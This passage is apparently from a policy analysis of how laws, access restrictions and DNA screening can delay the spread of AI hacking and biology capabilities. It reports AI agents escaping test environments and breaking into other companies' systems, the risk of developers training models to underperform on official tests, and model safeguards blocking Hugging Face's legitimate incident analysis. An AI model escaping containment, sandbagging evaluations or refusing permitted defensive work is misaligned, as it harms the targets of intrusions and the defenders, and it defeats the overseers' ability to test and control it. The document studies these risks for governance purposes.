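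Withholding weights is also easier to justify for biology than for hacking, because a model that helps people make a pathogen does not provide a vaccine as quickly. A developer whose tests cannot rule out serious help to novices should therefore keep the weights private, at least until screening covers nearly all DNA suppliers. Once people can download an equally capable model, screening matters more than whether the developer withholds its own.

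An attacker who used a downloaded model and a route that needs no synthetic DNA would face neither control, but would still need laboratory skill. The 2025 trial suggests that lack of skill was still a serious obstacle for novices, but it cannot show how long that will last. Trials with newer models would help, as would spending more on vaccines and hospital preparedness, which Gronvall recommends and which would also save lives in a natural pandemic.

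## Which controls current laws and bills create

Unlike the rules on DNA screening, AI laws place most of their duties on companies that train large models, and far fewer on companies that host the models or rent out the computers to run them.

Three sets of rules are in force: the EU's AI Act, California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (usually called SB 53) and China's rules for generative AI services. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that New York and Illinois have enacted laws too. Like California's, these rely on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. New York's takes effect in January 2027.

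The United States has no federal equivalent yet. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three serious congressional proposals: the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse, so the sponsors will probably have to start again.

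| Law or bill | Models covered | Power to stop a release | Open weights | Access, hosting and downstream inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (in force) | General-purpose models trained with over 10²⁵ operations, or that the Commission designates | Yes, but no approval needed before launch | Covered, with no exemption at this level | Hosts covered only in special cases |
| California's SB 53 (in force) | Models trained with over 10²⁶ operations | No | Covered, because publishing counts as deployment | No |
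| China's generative AI rules (in force) | Services for the mainland public | Yes, for the service | Covered once somebody offers a public service | Hosts of public services covered |
| FRONTIER Act (July text) | Models trained with over 10²⁶ operations | In an emergency | Covered, and publishing can require a new risk assessment | Emergency orders can limit users and channels of access |
| MONITOR Act | Advanced models | Yes, through a licence | Probably covered before publication | Main control is on the developer |
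| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Frontier models | Yes, if the model seems unacceptably dangerous | Probably covered before publication | Main controls are on the developer |

### The rules in force

The EU Act has the lowest computing threshold, a tenth of California's. A general-purpose model above it counts as posing *systemic risk* unless the developer persuades the European Commission otherwise. The Commission can also designate a model trained with less computing if its capabilities warrant it, which could include a small general model that was unusually good at virology. A specialised protein model would probably not be covered, because the Act's definition requires a model that can do a wide range of tasks.

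The developer of a systemic-risk model must test it, including by trying to make it misbehave, and assess and reduce its risks. The developer must also report serious incidents and protect the model's weights and the buildings that hold them. Foreign developers that put a model on the EU market have the same duties and must also appoint a representative there.

Open-source developers are exempt from some of the Act's ordinary paperwork if they publish the model's weights, architecture and usage information under a free licence. The exemption ends once the model poses systemic risk.

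Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these rules. It can demand documents, test a model and require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it. It can also fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the developer does not need permission to launch, so the Commission will usually act after a model is released. This works for a hosted model like Fable 5 but not for weights that people have already downloaded.

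SB 53 gives California no such power. According to TechBriefly's *California enacts Transparency in Frontier AI Act SB 53* (2025), large AI companies must publish how they follow best practices for safety and can report severe incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and employees who report dangers get more protection. The state's attorney general can seek civil penalties. The most extensive duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so some companies that publish the weights of very capable models may have to do little more than produce a report on each new model.

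In 2024 California's legislature passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which would have prohibited the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. SB 53 can still help indirectly, because employees, rivals and customers can hold a company to the safety plan it publishes. It does little to stop a company from publishing an honest plan and releasing a dangerous model anyway.

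China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services* (2023) apply to services rather than models. A company that offers generative AI to the mainland public must pass a security assessment and file details of its algorithm with the authorities if the service could influence public opinion or mobilise people. In practice, this requirement covers most public chatbots. Research that a company does not offer to the public is exempt.

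Uploading weights is not in itself a public service, so the filing system does not clearly let officials decide whether Moonshot or Z.ai may publish a model. They can stop publication by other means, as Webster argues. The assessment also focuses on what a chatbot tells its users, with much attention to political content, so a model could pass it and still be very good at writing exploits.

### The bills in Congress

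The FRONTIER Act began with the backing of three Republicans and three Democrats. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records that it went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee on 23 July and was still pending there. Lori Trahan, the bill's Democratic co-lead, has since revised it. Hashim and colleagues report that her Republican co-lead, Jay Obernolte, is not formally on the new version.

The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) divides developers into three groups. Anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations must publish a report on it at or before launch and tell the government about serious incidents within 72 hours. A developer with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years must also register, publish a safety framework and pay for a yearly audit. A developer with over $5 billion in revenue and $10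 billion in spending must hire a licensed *independent verification organisation* to assess its safety work at least every six months.

The spending tests spare small companies, but they do not measure danger. A company that spent $400 million over three years and built a model that hacks as well as Mythos 5 would only have to file the reports. Under the July text, officials would have to consider improvements in algorithms when they review the thresholds, but they could only raise the thresholds, not lower them. That looks like a mistake, since training keeps getting cheaper.

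The bill has no exemption for open weights. "Deploying" a model includes letting others copy or modify it, and the bill lists releasing weights as an example of a *substantial modification*, a change that can require a new risk assessment. So a developer that had safely offered a model through its own servers for six months could not simply rely on its old report when it published the weights.

The bill's definition of *catastrophic risk* requires a foreseeable risk that the model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model could contribute by giving help that is "not publicly available" with a biological, chemical, nuclear or cyber weapon. The bill excludes information that people can get in much the same form from a source other than an AI model of this kind.

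This is a marginal-risk test with an uncertain baseline. A developer could argue that the hacking help its model gives is already publicly available because anyone can download Kimi K3.1 Pro. The exclusion suggests that Congress did not want other models to count, but the exclusion applies to information, while the phrase about weapons applies to assistance. If the developer's reading prevailed, each open-weight release would make the next one easier to justify, much as under DeepSeek's policy. Congress could prevent this dispute by stating in both places which sources count.

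The single-incident rule also leaves out a lot of crime. If a model helped gangs extort $5 million from each of 300 hospitals, the total would be $1.5 billion, but no single incident would come close to the threshold unless people were also badly hurt.

If a catastrophic risk were imminent, the Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use. The order could apply only to certain users or purposes, or only until the developer added a particular safeguard, which would make it more precise than the June export order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The Secretary would also have to describe the danger, set conditions for lifting the order and give written findings for a final order. Had these requirements applied to the June order, Anthropic would have had a specific claim to answer.

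A verification organisation that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the Secretary within 72 hours, but it would not run this process itself. The organisations would need to be independent of the AI industry, although developers would hire them. The bill would protect them from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe caused by a model they had assessed. This protection might be needed to attract more than a few firms, but it would leave the loss of a licence as the main penalty for a careless assessment.

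*Congress moves at tech pace* calls the July version "a visibility bill at heart", but one with a strong enforcement power. That seems fair, since the bill would mainly produce reports, and the power to block a model would apply only when disaster looked close. Hashim and colleagues describe Trahan's revised version as the least prescriptive of the three proposals, with no binding federal safety standards.

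The MONITOR Act, from the Democratic senator Adam Schiff, would go further. It would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, and would rely on independent verification organisations. Approval in advance makes most sense for open weights, because nobody can recall them after release. For a hosted model, a delay of several months might harm honest users more than it protects anyone.

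The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies released them or used them internally. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block those that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, wrote the bill. Targeted News Service dates the release of the draft text to 2 December 2026, about two weeks after the sponsors published an outline.

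The draft would also let CAISI require developers to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow or the resources used to develop them. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research. The draft would be a rare law that acts on a capability before any model has it. But it would bind only developers subject to American law, and limiting only them would give others time to catch up.

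The draft's emergency powers would start almost immediately, but most of its other measures would start 18 months after it passed. If Congress passed it in March 2027, those measures would start around September 2028. Assuming open-weight models trail the best models by about six months, they would by then be well ahead of every model on sale when the law passed. Hashim and colleagues call the delay the draft's biggest problem, which seems right, though the government would need some of that time to hire people able to test the models.

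In Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Jacobs calls the proposal "a floor – not a ceiling", so states could still pass stronger laws. None of the three current proposals would override stronger state laws, which is a change from earlier in the year. The Great American AI Act, a draft that Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026) compares with state laws, would have overridden state rules on AI development generally. The July FRONTIER Act grew out of that draft and narrowed the override to three functions. Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act* quotes a supporter who preferred uniform standards to a patchwork of 50 state laws. One set of rules would be cheaper for developers, but until Congress passes a law, the state laws are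 the only American ones written specifically for frontier models.

### A foreign model on a local server

Suppose a company in Singapore trains a general-purpose model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations, and the model is better at building exploits than any model people can already download. On Monday the company posts the weights online, and by Tuesday unrelated businesses in Frankfurt, Los Angeles and Shanghai are selling access to the model.

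**Frankfurt.** The Singapore company should have notified the Commission and tested the model. Giving the weights away as part of its business does not exempt it. The Commission could fine the company and tell it to withdraw the model, and the company might delete its page. But the business in Frankfurt could keep running its copy, because it is not normally the *provider*, the party with duties under these rules.

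The Commission's 2025 guidelines give two exceptions. The Frankfurt business becomes a provider if it retrains the model using more than about a third of the computing used to train the original. It can also become one if the Singapore company clearly barred use in the EU and the Frankfurt business built the model into its own product anyway. A foreign developer could therefore pass its duties to local businesses by barring EU use in its licence, though the Commission would then have a business in the EU that it could fine.

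Under SB 53, the Singapore company would have to publish a report on its model, and perhaps a safety framework if it earned enough. The attorney general could sue the company if it failed to publish the report, but the business in Los Angeles would have no obligations under the law and could carry on.

The FRONTIER Act covers entities that operate in "interstate or foreign commerce", which probably includes a foreign company that offers weights to Americans. If the Commerce Secretary found an imminent catastrophic risk, an emergency order would take effect when the Singapore company received it, and would normally cover modified versions of the model too. The order would also bind others who knew of it and acted "in concert or participation" with the developer. A host with a contract and a share of the revenue would fit that description, but a host that downloaded the files without contacting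 the developer could argue that it was acting alone.

Under the MONITOR Act, the release would have needed approval. Whether that helps depends on how the law treats uploads from abroad and whether it stops American companies from hosting unapproved models. A fine on a company with no American assets would be hard to collect, but the law would be easier to enforce against a host in Los Angeles, which has servers and bank accounts in the country. The SAFE AI Act raises the same questions. It would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, but that rule may not help a hospital attacked on a criminal's instructions, because the criminal intended the attack.

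China has the clearest rule on hosting, but designed it largely for a different problem. In Shanghai, the authorities could act against the host directly, since it needs an assessment and a filing to serve the public. They can also have foreign services blocked for breaking the rules. But the host might escape the filing rules by selling only to other companies, and the assessment might not test for hacking.

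The computing threshold could change these answers. If better algorithms had let the Singapore company train the same model with 5 × 10²⁵ operations, the EU Act would still cover it automatically, but SB 53 and the July FRONTIER Act would not.

### Models used only inside a company

A company can use a model for months without releasing it. During that time someone could steal the weights, or the model could cause harm by itself. Jacobs complains that companies write their own rules while their models break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems. Anthropic and OpenAI have both disclosed such incidents.

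In October 2026, The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* said the Commission had reportedly asked both companies about their testing and containment. On 4 December, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations as soon as that month. Some lawyers think the Commission lacks the authority, because the EU Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market.

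On a plain reading, an escape during a test before launch falls within that exemption. The best counterargument depends on whether the model was already on sale when it escaped, or was a minor variant of one that was. If so, the developer can't easily describe it as a product that had not reached the market. To establish this, the Commission would need records from the companies, which know much more about their unreleased models than it does.

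The exemption also excludes "testing in real world conditions", which the Act defines as a trial of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation. Another company's network is part of the real world, but the developers presumably intended their agents to stay inside the test environment, which weakens the argument that this exclusion applies. The Act's introductory text gives the Commission some further support, since it states that systemic-risk models should always be subject to the relevant duties, even when a company uses them only internally. Courts use such text to interpret a law, but it can't override the articles.

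If the lawyers are right, the exemption would usually only delay supervision until launch, but it could last indefinitely for a model the developer never launches. A company might then face more scrutiny over a fairly safe model it sold than over a much more dangerous one it kept for its own research.

American lawmakers have dealt with internal use more directly. SB 53 requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of catastrophic risks from internal use. The July FRONTIER Act would impose a similar duty, normally every three months, and its safety frameworks would have to cover the decision to use a model internally. The verification organisations would also examine internal use. A loss of control would count as a serious incident, so the developer would normally have 72 hours to report an escape. If people were in imminent danger, it would have 24 hours to alert law enforcement.

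Reports would not keep a model contained, but officials could use them to decide where to look. The SAFE AI Act would add a test before internal use, which could catch a problem earlier. The MONITOR Act's approval step applies to release, so it seems less suited to a model that never leaves the company. China's rules exempt research that does not provide a service to the public.

Testing models before internal use is difficult in practice because developers constantly use unfinished models, and evaluators could not examine every version. They could more reasonably require a test before a company gives a model internet access, lets it run for days without supervision, or puts it to work on the company's own security. An escape would also do the most damage if it happened during one of these uses.

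### The Manchester Compact

The company in Singapore could ignore most of these laws if its own government did nothing. An international agreement might help. On 30 November 2026, the UK Prime Minister's Office announced in *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI* that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek one, called the "Manchester Compact". It would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI.

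The G20 includes the United States, China and the EU, so a G20 deal would cover the home governments of nearly all the leading developers. Disclosure could be the part of a deal that helps most against misuse. Moonshot gave short notice before it published Kimi K3's weights, which gave AISI and CAISI time for a first assessment. If governments agreed that developers should always give such notice and share their own test results, defenders elsewhere could at least begin work before the weights were available to download. Common checks might also let one country accept another's tests, though American and Chinese officials may be reluctant to show each other what their best models can do.

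None of the Compact's four subjects specifically covers publishing weights or checks on hosts, and principles alone would not oblige anyone to take a model down. Singapore is not a member of the G20, so it would have to join separately. Britain has no general law on frontier models. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the prime minister, Andy Burnham, indicated that international principles should come before a dedicated British AI bill. Other governments may reasonably ask why they should bind their developers before Britain binds its own.

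## Designing a combined system, and what it costs

Even if the G20 agreed on common principles, governments would still have to choose which controls to use, in what order and for how long. The cases from 2025 and 2026 give some guidance, although most estimates of the time gained are rough.

| Case | Capability | Control used | Route of spread | Time gained | Who bore the cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
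| US chip controls and the 2025 rule | AI ability in general | Limits on exports of chips and weights | Chinese developers training their own models | Probably a few months from chip controls, none from the rule | Chip makers and foreign buyers |
| Claude Mythos | Hacking | Access for trusted partners only | Other developers catching up, then open release | Nearly five months | Defenders outside the programme |
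| June 2026 export order | Hacking | Ban on foreign users | Feared use by foreign intelligence services | None that anyone has shown | Everyone using Fable 5, and many partners |
| Copying of Claude | Mainly coding and reasoning | Checks on accounts, less revealing answers | Distillation | Perhaps weeks or a few months | Researchers and users of privacy services |
| Kimi K3 | Hacking | Notice before publication | Open release | Eleven days | Almost nobody |
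| DeepSeek's release policy | Four areas of risk | Conditions for publishing weights | Open release | None yet | DeepSeek and its users, if it withholds a model |
| Biology | Help with biological weapons | Safeguards on hosted models, DNA screening | Open release | Unknown, but screening works after release | Biologists and DNA suppliers |
| Laws and bills | Several | Duties on developers | Open release, and use inside companies | Unknown | Mostly developers |

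Controls that gained time gained days or months, not years. The gain usually ended when another developer caught up and published its model's weights, which the people who imposed the control could not prevent. Much of the burden fell on those who had no say in the decision, such as hospitals outside Project Glasswing.

The time was also much less useful to volunteer projects than to well-staffed organisations such as Mozilla, and *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (2026) suggests why. It treats an organisation's repair work as a queue. If AI finds flaws faster than the staff can repair them, the queue grows and the staff get worse at picking out the urgent ones, while attackers need less time to exploit the flaws that remain. In that case, faster discovery alone does not make the organisation safer. This result comes from a simulation, but it fits what happened to the volunteers.

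DNA screening is an exception to the general pattern because it keeps working after a model becomes public. The June export order departs from the pattern in the other direction, with large downsides and no visible benefit.

A model can also do harm without spreading. In July 2026, AI agents broke into the systems of the download site Hugging Face. According to *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, OpenAI later traced the intrusion mainly to an internal research model that it was testing with reduced safeguards. A rule on release would not have helped because OpenAI had not released the model, so a combined system has to start before release.

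### When a model needs its own controls

Controls on individual models cost honest users something and seldom work for long, so a government needs a test for when they are worth it. The cases suggest that a model-level control is necessary when four conditions all hold:

- The harm would be severe.
- Few of the models that attackers can actually use have the ability. A closed model with effective safeguards does not count towards this number, but a downloadable one does.
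- Defences are not ready.
- Attackers need no other scarce input that somebody could control instead.

Mythos Preview met all four conditions in April 2026. It could build working attacks, no downloadable model came close, thousands of flaws were unrepaired, and a hacker needs little else besides a computer and a target. The bypass that led to the June order is a much weaker case. If Anthropic's account is correct, the bypass exposed minor flaws that a downloadable Chinese model could also find.

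**Hacking.** Some people doubt that even Mythos Preview met the first condition. In October, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" if someone had accidentally released its weights in April. GLM-5.3 had been available to download for over a month when Lambert made this argument, with little public sign of the predicted disaster. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) partly qualified the claim after two weeks of serious new flaws, including those in PHP. Lambert still largely stood by it, but nervously, and now expected an expensive and turbulent period for the software industry.

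Defenders had nearly five months to make repairs before GLM-5.3 arrived, so a quiet September may not show what would have happened in April. But most of the flaws Anthropic had reported to open-source projects were still unrepaired in September, which weakens this objection. Lambert's evidence is a good reason to doubt that hacking models justify restrictions lasting years. It is less persuasive against a restriction of a few months, which is less burdensome and so can be justified by a smaller danger.

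By December 2026, a new model about as good as Mythos 5 no longer met the second condition. *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that in AISI's latest tests, Kimi K3.1 Pro completed a full attack on a small simulated company network in three of ten attempts, compared with two of ten for Mythos 5. Each successful attack cost about $42, and the model refused none of the tasks. As before, the networks had no active human defenders.

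OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra broke into AISI's hardest network, which K3.1 Pro and Mythos 5 had both failed to breach. No downloadable model is known to do this yet, and defences have not caught up even with the older models. So all four conditions seem to hold for the newest hacking models. OpenAI can still sell access to them, as long as it keeps the weights secure and the safeguards work. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects open-weight models to reach this level in 2027, so these controls will probably be useful for months.

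**Biology.** The first and third conditions clearly hold, since a pandemic could kill millions of people before a vaccine was ready. Whether the second holds depends on the kind of help the model gives. Downloadable models already seem able to give novices a lot of help with planning, so withholding another model that does only this would achieve little. No downloadable model has been shown to be able to coach a novice through the laboratory work, so a developer whose model might be able to should keep its weights private.

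The fourth condition only partly holds. DNA screening controls an input that most attackers would need, but it still has large gaps. Until it covers nearly everyone, it cannot replace controls on models.

Under this test, a restriction on hacking capabilities should last for months, until an equally good model is available to download, while one on biology capabilities may need to last for years, until the downstream controls work. If another developer published a dangerous biology model before then, the biology restriction would also lose most of its value, and that loss would be much more serious than for hacking. Governments therefore have a stronger reason to agree in advance that nobody will publish such a model.

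### A sequence of controls

A combined system could work in six steps. The periods given here are illustrative.

1. The developer and a government testing body, such as AISI or CAISI, test the model before the developer gives it internet access or lets outsiders use it.
2. If the four conditions hold, the developer restricts access immediately. A regulator confirms, changes or lifts the restriction within two weeks.
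3. Defenders get access first, starting with those whose repairs protect the most people.
4. The testing body tracks how quickly downloadable models are catching up.
5. The agencies responsible for computer security and public health use the time to strengthen downstream controls.
6. The restriction ends after six months unless the regulator renews it.

*Small models, big threats* (2026) warns that a dishonest developer could train a model to do badly on official tests while keeping its harmful abilities. Testers should therefore retrain copies of the model to reveal what it can do, much as OpenAI did before publishing gpt-oss.

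**Why the order of access matters.** *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) uses a mathematical model of a race between a defender and an attacker to study the third step. The defender has to find a flaw, write a fix, test it, release it and wait for users to install it. The attacker only has to find the flaw, or work it out from the published fix, and build an exploit. An AI developer decides when each side gets a new AI model that speeds up this work.

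The defender did best when it got the new model before the attacker. Giving the model to both sides at once did not help the defender, and could make things worse, because the attacker still had fewer steps to complete. Withholding it from both did not help the defender either. Software companies already rely on a similar head start over attackers, the usual 90 days before a flaw becomes public.

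Landolt and colleagues partly relied on a panel of language models to estimate how much AI speeds up each step, so their numbers are weak evidence. Their general point, that the gap between attackers and defenders matters more than the level they share, does not seem to depend on those numbers. But the gap exists only while attackers cannot get a comparable model elsewhere. Defenders also benefit from a head start only if they use it, so *Who Does Withholding Delay?* recommends tying early access to concrete milestones, such as tested patches and the number of open-source programs covered.

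**When to end or renew.** The regulator should publish its criteria for ending or renewing a restriction before imposing it. It could end the restriction when attackers can download a comparable model, or when defences reach a stated level. For hacking, that level might be reached when 90% of the serious flaws reported by researchers have fixes, and those fixes are installed on most of the affected computers. For biology, it might be reached when test orders confirm that nearly all DNA suppliers screen their orders. If neither condition is met but defenders are making progress, the regulator could renew the restriction. If they are not making progress, it should first find out why, because another six months may achieve equally little.

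Some events should trigger an earlier review. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* lists new foreign weights, a large fall in the cost of running a model, evidence that people have removed the safeguards, and a failure to deliver promised protections.

Measuring whether defences are ready will be difficult. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) suggests defining the outcome that society wants, identifying the capacities that should produce it, and designing ways to measure them. Counting the days between a patch's release and its installation is fairly easy, but judging whether a country's hospitals could cope with an outbreak is much harder. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes current efforts to build resilience as uneven and largely untested, so a regulator might not know whether a target had been met until something went wrong.

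**Who decides, and who hears appeals.** The developer should make the first decision because it can act within hours. But it may want to release too early to beat a competitor, or keep a restriction that is good for its business, so a separate regulator should make the final decision, using facts established by the testing body. If the same agency ran the tests and made the decision, it might be reluctant to admit that its tests were wrong.

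Different people would need different kinds of appeal:

- A developer could appeal to an independent panel with the technical knowledge and security clearance to examine the evidence, and then to a court. The panel might have ten working days. An emergency order would stay in force meanwhile, but would end automatically after 30 days without a full decision.
- A defender who is refused access could ask someone outside the AI company to review the refusal. This matters most for security firms, since the AI company may sell competing products.
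- A foreign government could ask for consultation before a restriction affects its hospitals or power companies.

Under these rules, the Commerce Department could still have acted quickly in June 2026. But it would have had to give its reasons to a panel, which could have compared Amazon's findings with Anthropic's tests of other models. The panel might have upheld the order, at least for Mythos 5.

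### A timing example

Suppose a developer finishes a model with a new hacking ability. Open-weight models follow in 6 months, and defenders need 9 months to make and install the necessary repairs. Attackers then have 3 months in which they can use the ability against unprepared targets. If *L* is the capability lag and *D* is the time that defenders need, the period of exposure is

*E = D − L*

or zero if the defenders finish first.

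Slowing the spread by 2 months raises *L* to 8 and reduces the exposure to 1 month. Speeding up the defence by 2 months lowers *D* to 7 and also reduces the exposure to 1 month. Doing both removes the exposure with a month to spare. The table shows the months of exposure for different lags, and for a case in which someone steals the model after one month.

| When attackers get the ability | No change | Spread slowed by 2 months | Defence faster by 2 months | Both |
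|---|---|---|---|---|
| After 4 months, by open release | 5 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| After 6 months, by open release | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| After 8 months, by open release | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After 1 month, by theft | 8 | 8 | 6 | 6 |

The two measures are equally good as long as attackers wait for an open release. AISI says the lag for hacking has broadly stayed between 4 and 7 months, so in this example some exposure would probably remain unless governments took both measures.

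Faster repairs protect against every attacker, including someone who has already stolen a model's weights. A measure that slows publication, such as a limit on chip exports, does nothing about that person. Governments can also expect to keep most of the benefit of faster repairs when the next model arrives, whereas they would have to keep enforcing a limit on the spread of dangerous capabilities. Sytsma's framework suggests that this enforcement becomes more expensive as more people can afford those capabilities.

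Slowing the spread has an advantage too, because faster repairs help only the organisations that install them. A slower spread gives every target two more months, including a water company that won't replace its software this decade.

Neither the lag nor the repair time is really fixed. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* gives a formula for the chance that a defender who gets early access finishes before attackers obtain a substitute. If the model's developer never publishes the weights, the formula simplifies to

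*P = a / (a + d)*

where *a* is the average time that attackers need and *d* is the average time that the defender needs. With averages of 6 and 9 months, the defender finishes first only 40% of the time. Slowing the attackers by 2 months raises this to 47%, and speeding up the defender by 2 months raises it to 46%. So the two measures are again about equally good, but neither comes close to guaranteeing success.

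In one of the paper's examples, attackers need 3 months on average and the defender needs 2 years. The defender's chance is then about 11%, whether the head start lasts one year or forever. A long restriction can therefore protect almost nobody. The formula assumes that each side's chance of finishing in a given month stays the same however long it has been working. This is unrealistic for a repair programme that is nearly complete, so the percentages are only a rough guide.

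### What the system would cost

Restrictions on hacking help can block defenders. After the July break-in, Hugging Face tried to use leading hosted models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker, but their safeguards blocked the requests because the records contained real attack commands. Hugging Face then completed the analysis with GLM-5.2 on its own servers. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* uses this as an example of safeguards delaying a defender during an emergency, but acknowledges that one incident cannot show how often this happens.

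Hugging Face itself recommended keeping the safeguards and having a vetted model ready on one's own servers. Providers could also create an emergency mode for people who respond to attacks, with access approved one case at a time and their actions reviewed later. These measures are sensible, but they work only for organisations that have prepared. A small hospital will probably discover only on the day of an attack that it needs emergency access.

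Small countries have a similar problem. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the United States and China control about 90% of the computing power used to develop and run frontier AI. Other countries may have to make political concessions to keep their access. The United Arab Emirates, for example, accepted limits on its cooperation with China. Woodward and Rogoyski want the producing countries to publish their criteria, consult allies before imposing restrictions and preserve access for foreign defenders. *The Open-Weight Paradox* proposes that regional bodies under organisations such as the African Union or ASEAN handle disputes and verify compliance with rules built into AI chips. Similar bodies could hear complaints about access to models.

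The combined system would not force the United States or China to share a model it considered vital to its security. Small countries would still need open-weight models as a backup, so the system would work better for them if it left most open models unrestricted.

**Privacy.** A provider that checks identities and monitors requests learns a lot about its customers. A security team may have to reveal its employer's weaknesses, and a biologist unpublished research. Thieves could also target the provider's records, and governments could seek them for other purposes. Hugging Face avoided sending evidence about its compromised systems to any outside AI company by running GLM-5.2 itself.

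Providers could reduce the loss of privacy by checking identities only for the most dangerous uses and deleting records after a short period. A separate organisation could confirm that someone works for a hospital's security team and give the provider only a code number. The provider could still ban that number after misuse, and an investigator with a court order could find out whose it was. But the provider would still need to see the requests to monitor them. People who cannot accept that would need to run a model on their own computers, and they may not be able to get one with the most restricted abilities.

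**Market concentration.** Large companies can afford tests, lawyers and secure buildings more easily than small ones, so strict rules may leave fewer competitors. Gertz and Kilcrease (2026), in *Who Will Make Money on AI?*, warn that a government could lose power over an AI provider that became too big to fail. They also accept that having many providers makes it harder to control access to powerful AI and agree on safety practices. *Mapping AI Policy* (2026) similarly says that a measure that decentralises AI may make other rules harder to enforce.

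No design fully avoids this trade-off, but applying the rules only to models that meet the four conditions would spare most small companies. Regulators could also require a developer that restricts a model to offer security firms, including its competitors, access on equal terms. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* points out that restricted access can protect a developer's income whether or not it gives defenders a useful head start. This is another reason to let someone other than the developer decide on renewals, and to ask for evidence of repairs.

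**Displacement.** *The Open-Weight Paradox* argues that restrictions push people into less visible channels. It cites a smuggling network that moved at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025, and a survey in which 69% of organisations suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited AI tools. The smuggling case is relevant, but it shows only that some people evaded the controls, not that the controls failed overall. The survey is weaker evidence, because an employee who uses a banned chatbot to write emails is not much like a criminal looking for exploits.

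The paper distinguishes restriction alone from restriction combined with a legal alternative, such as subsidised access to monitored cloud services. It predicts that the combination would keep more people where someone can notice misuse, although those determined to avoid supervision would still leave. This seems right, and it is a reason to give defenders access quickly and keep refusals rare. Once honest users have a good alternative, fewer people will go elsewhere, and those who do will warrant more suspicion.

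The paper favors allowing open weights and building the controls into AI chips. For example, chips could keep a secure record of large training runs and lose some of their abilities if they missed a regular check. But older chips without these features would stay in use for years, and the manufacturers would have to cooperate. This approach might help with models in the 2030s, but not with next year's models.

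**Restrictions that outlive their purpose.** Kapoor and Narayanan, in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, fear that controls on AI would permanently expand government power. Each new digital technology with dangerous uses would raise the same questions again and could bring demands for further restrictions, whereas governments did not have to rebuild the system for controlling nuclear weapons every few years.

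The history of encryption supports this concern. Woodward and Rogoyski note that the United States did not dismantle most of its export restrictions on encryption until 2000, years after home computers could run strong encryption. Officials had little to gain by lifting the restrictions earlier and might have taken the blame if a criminal had then used encryption.

An automatic end date changes those incentives, because officials must act to keep a restriction rather than to remove it. They may still renew it out of habit. The law could make that harder by requiring, for each renewal, new test results and a public account of how defenders have used the time so far.

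Automatic end dates are better suited to hacking than to biology. If a restriction on a hacking model ends a few months too early, there will probably be more break-ins, but defenders can still repair the flaws. A mistake with a biology model could be far worse, so it would be safer to keep the restriction until the regulator confirms that the defences work. Since this gives the government a power with no fixed end date, the law should state from the start what level of DNA screening would end the restriction, and let developers go to court if the regulator ignores that standard.
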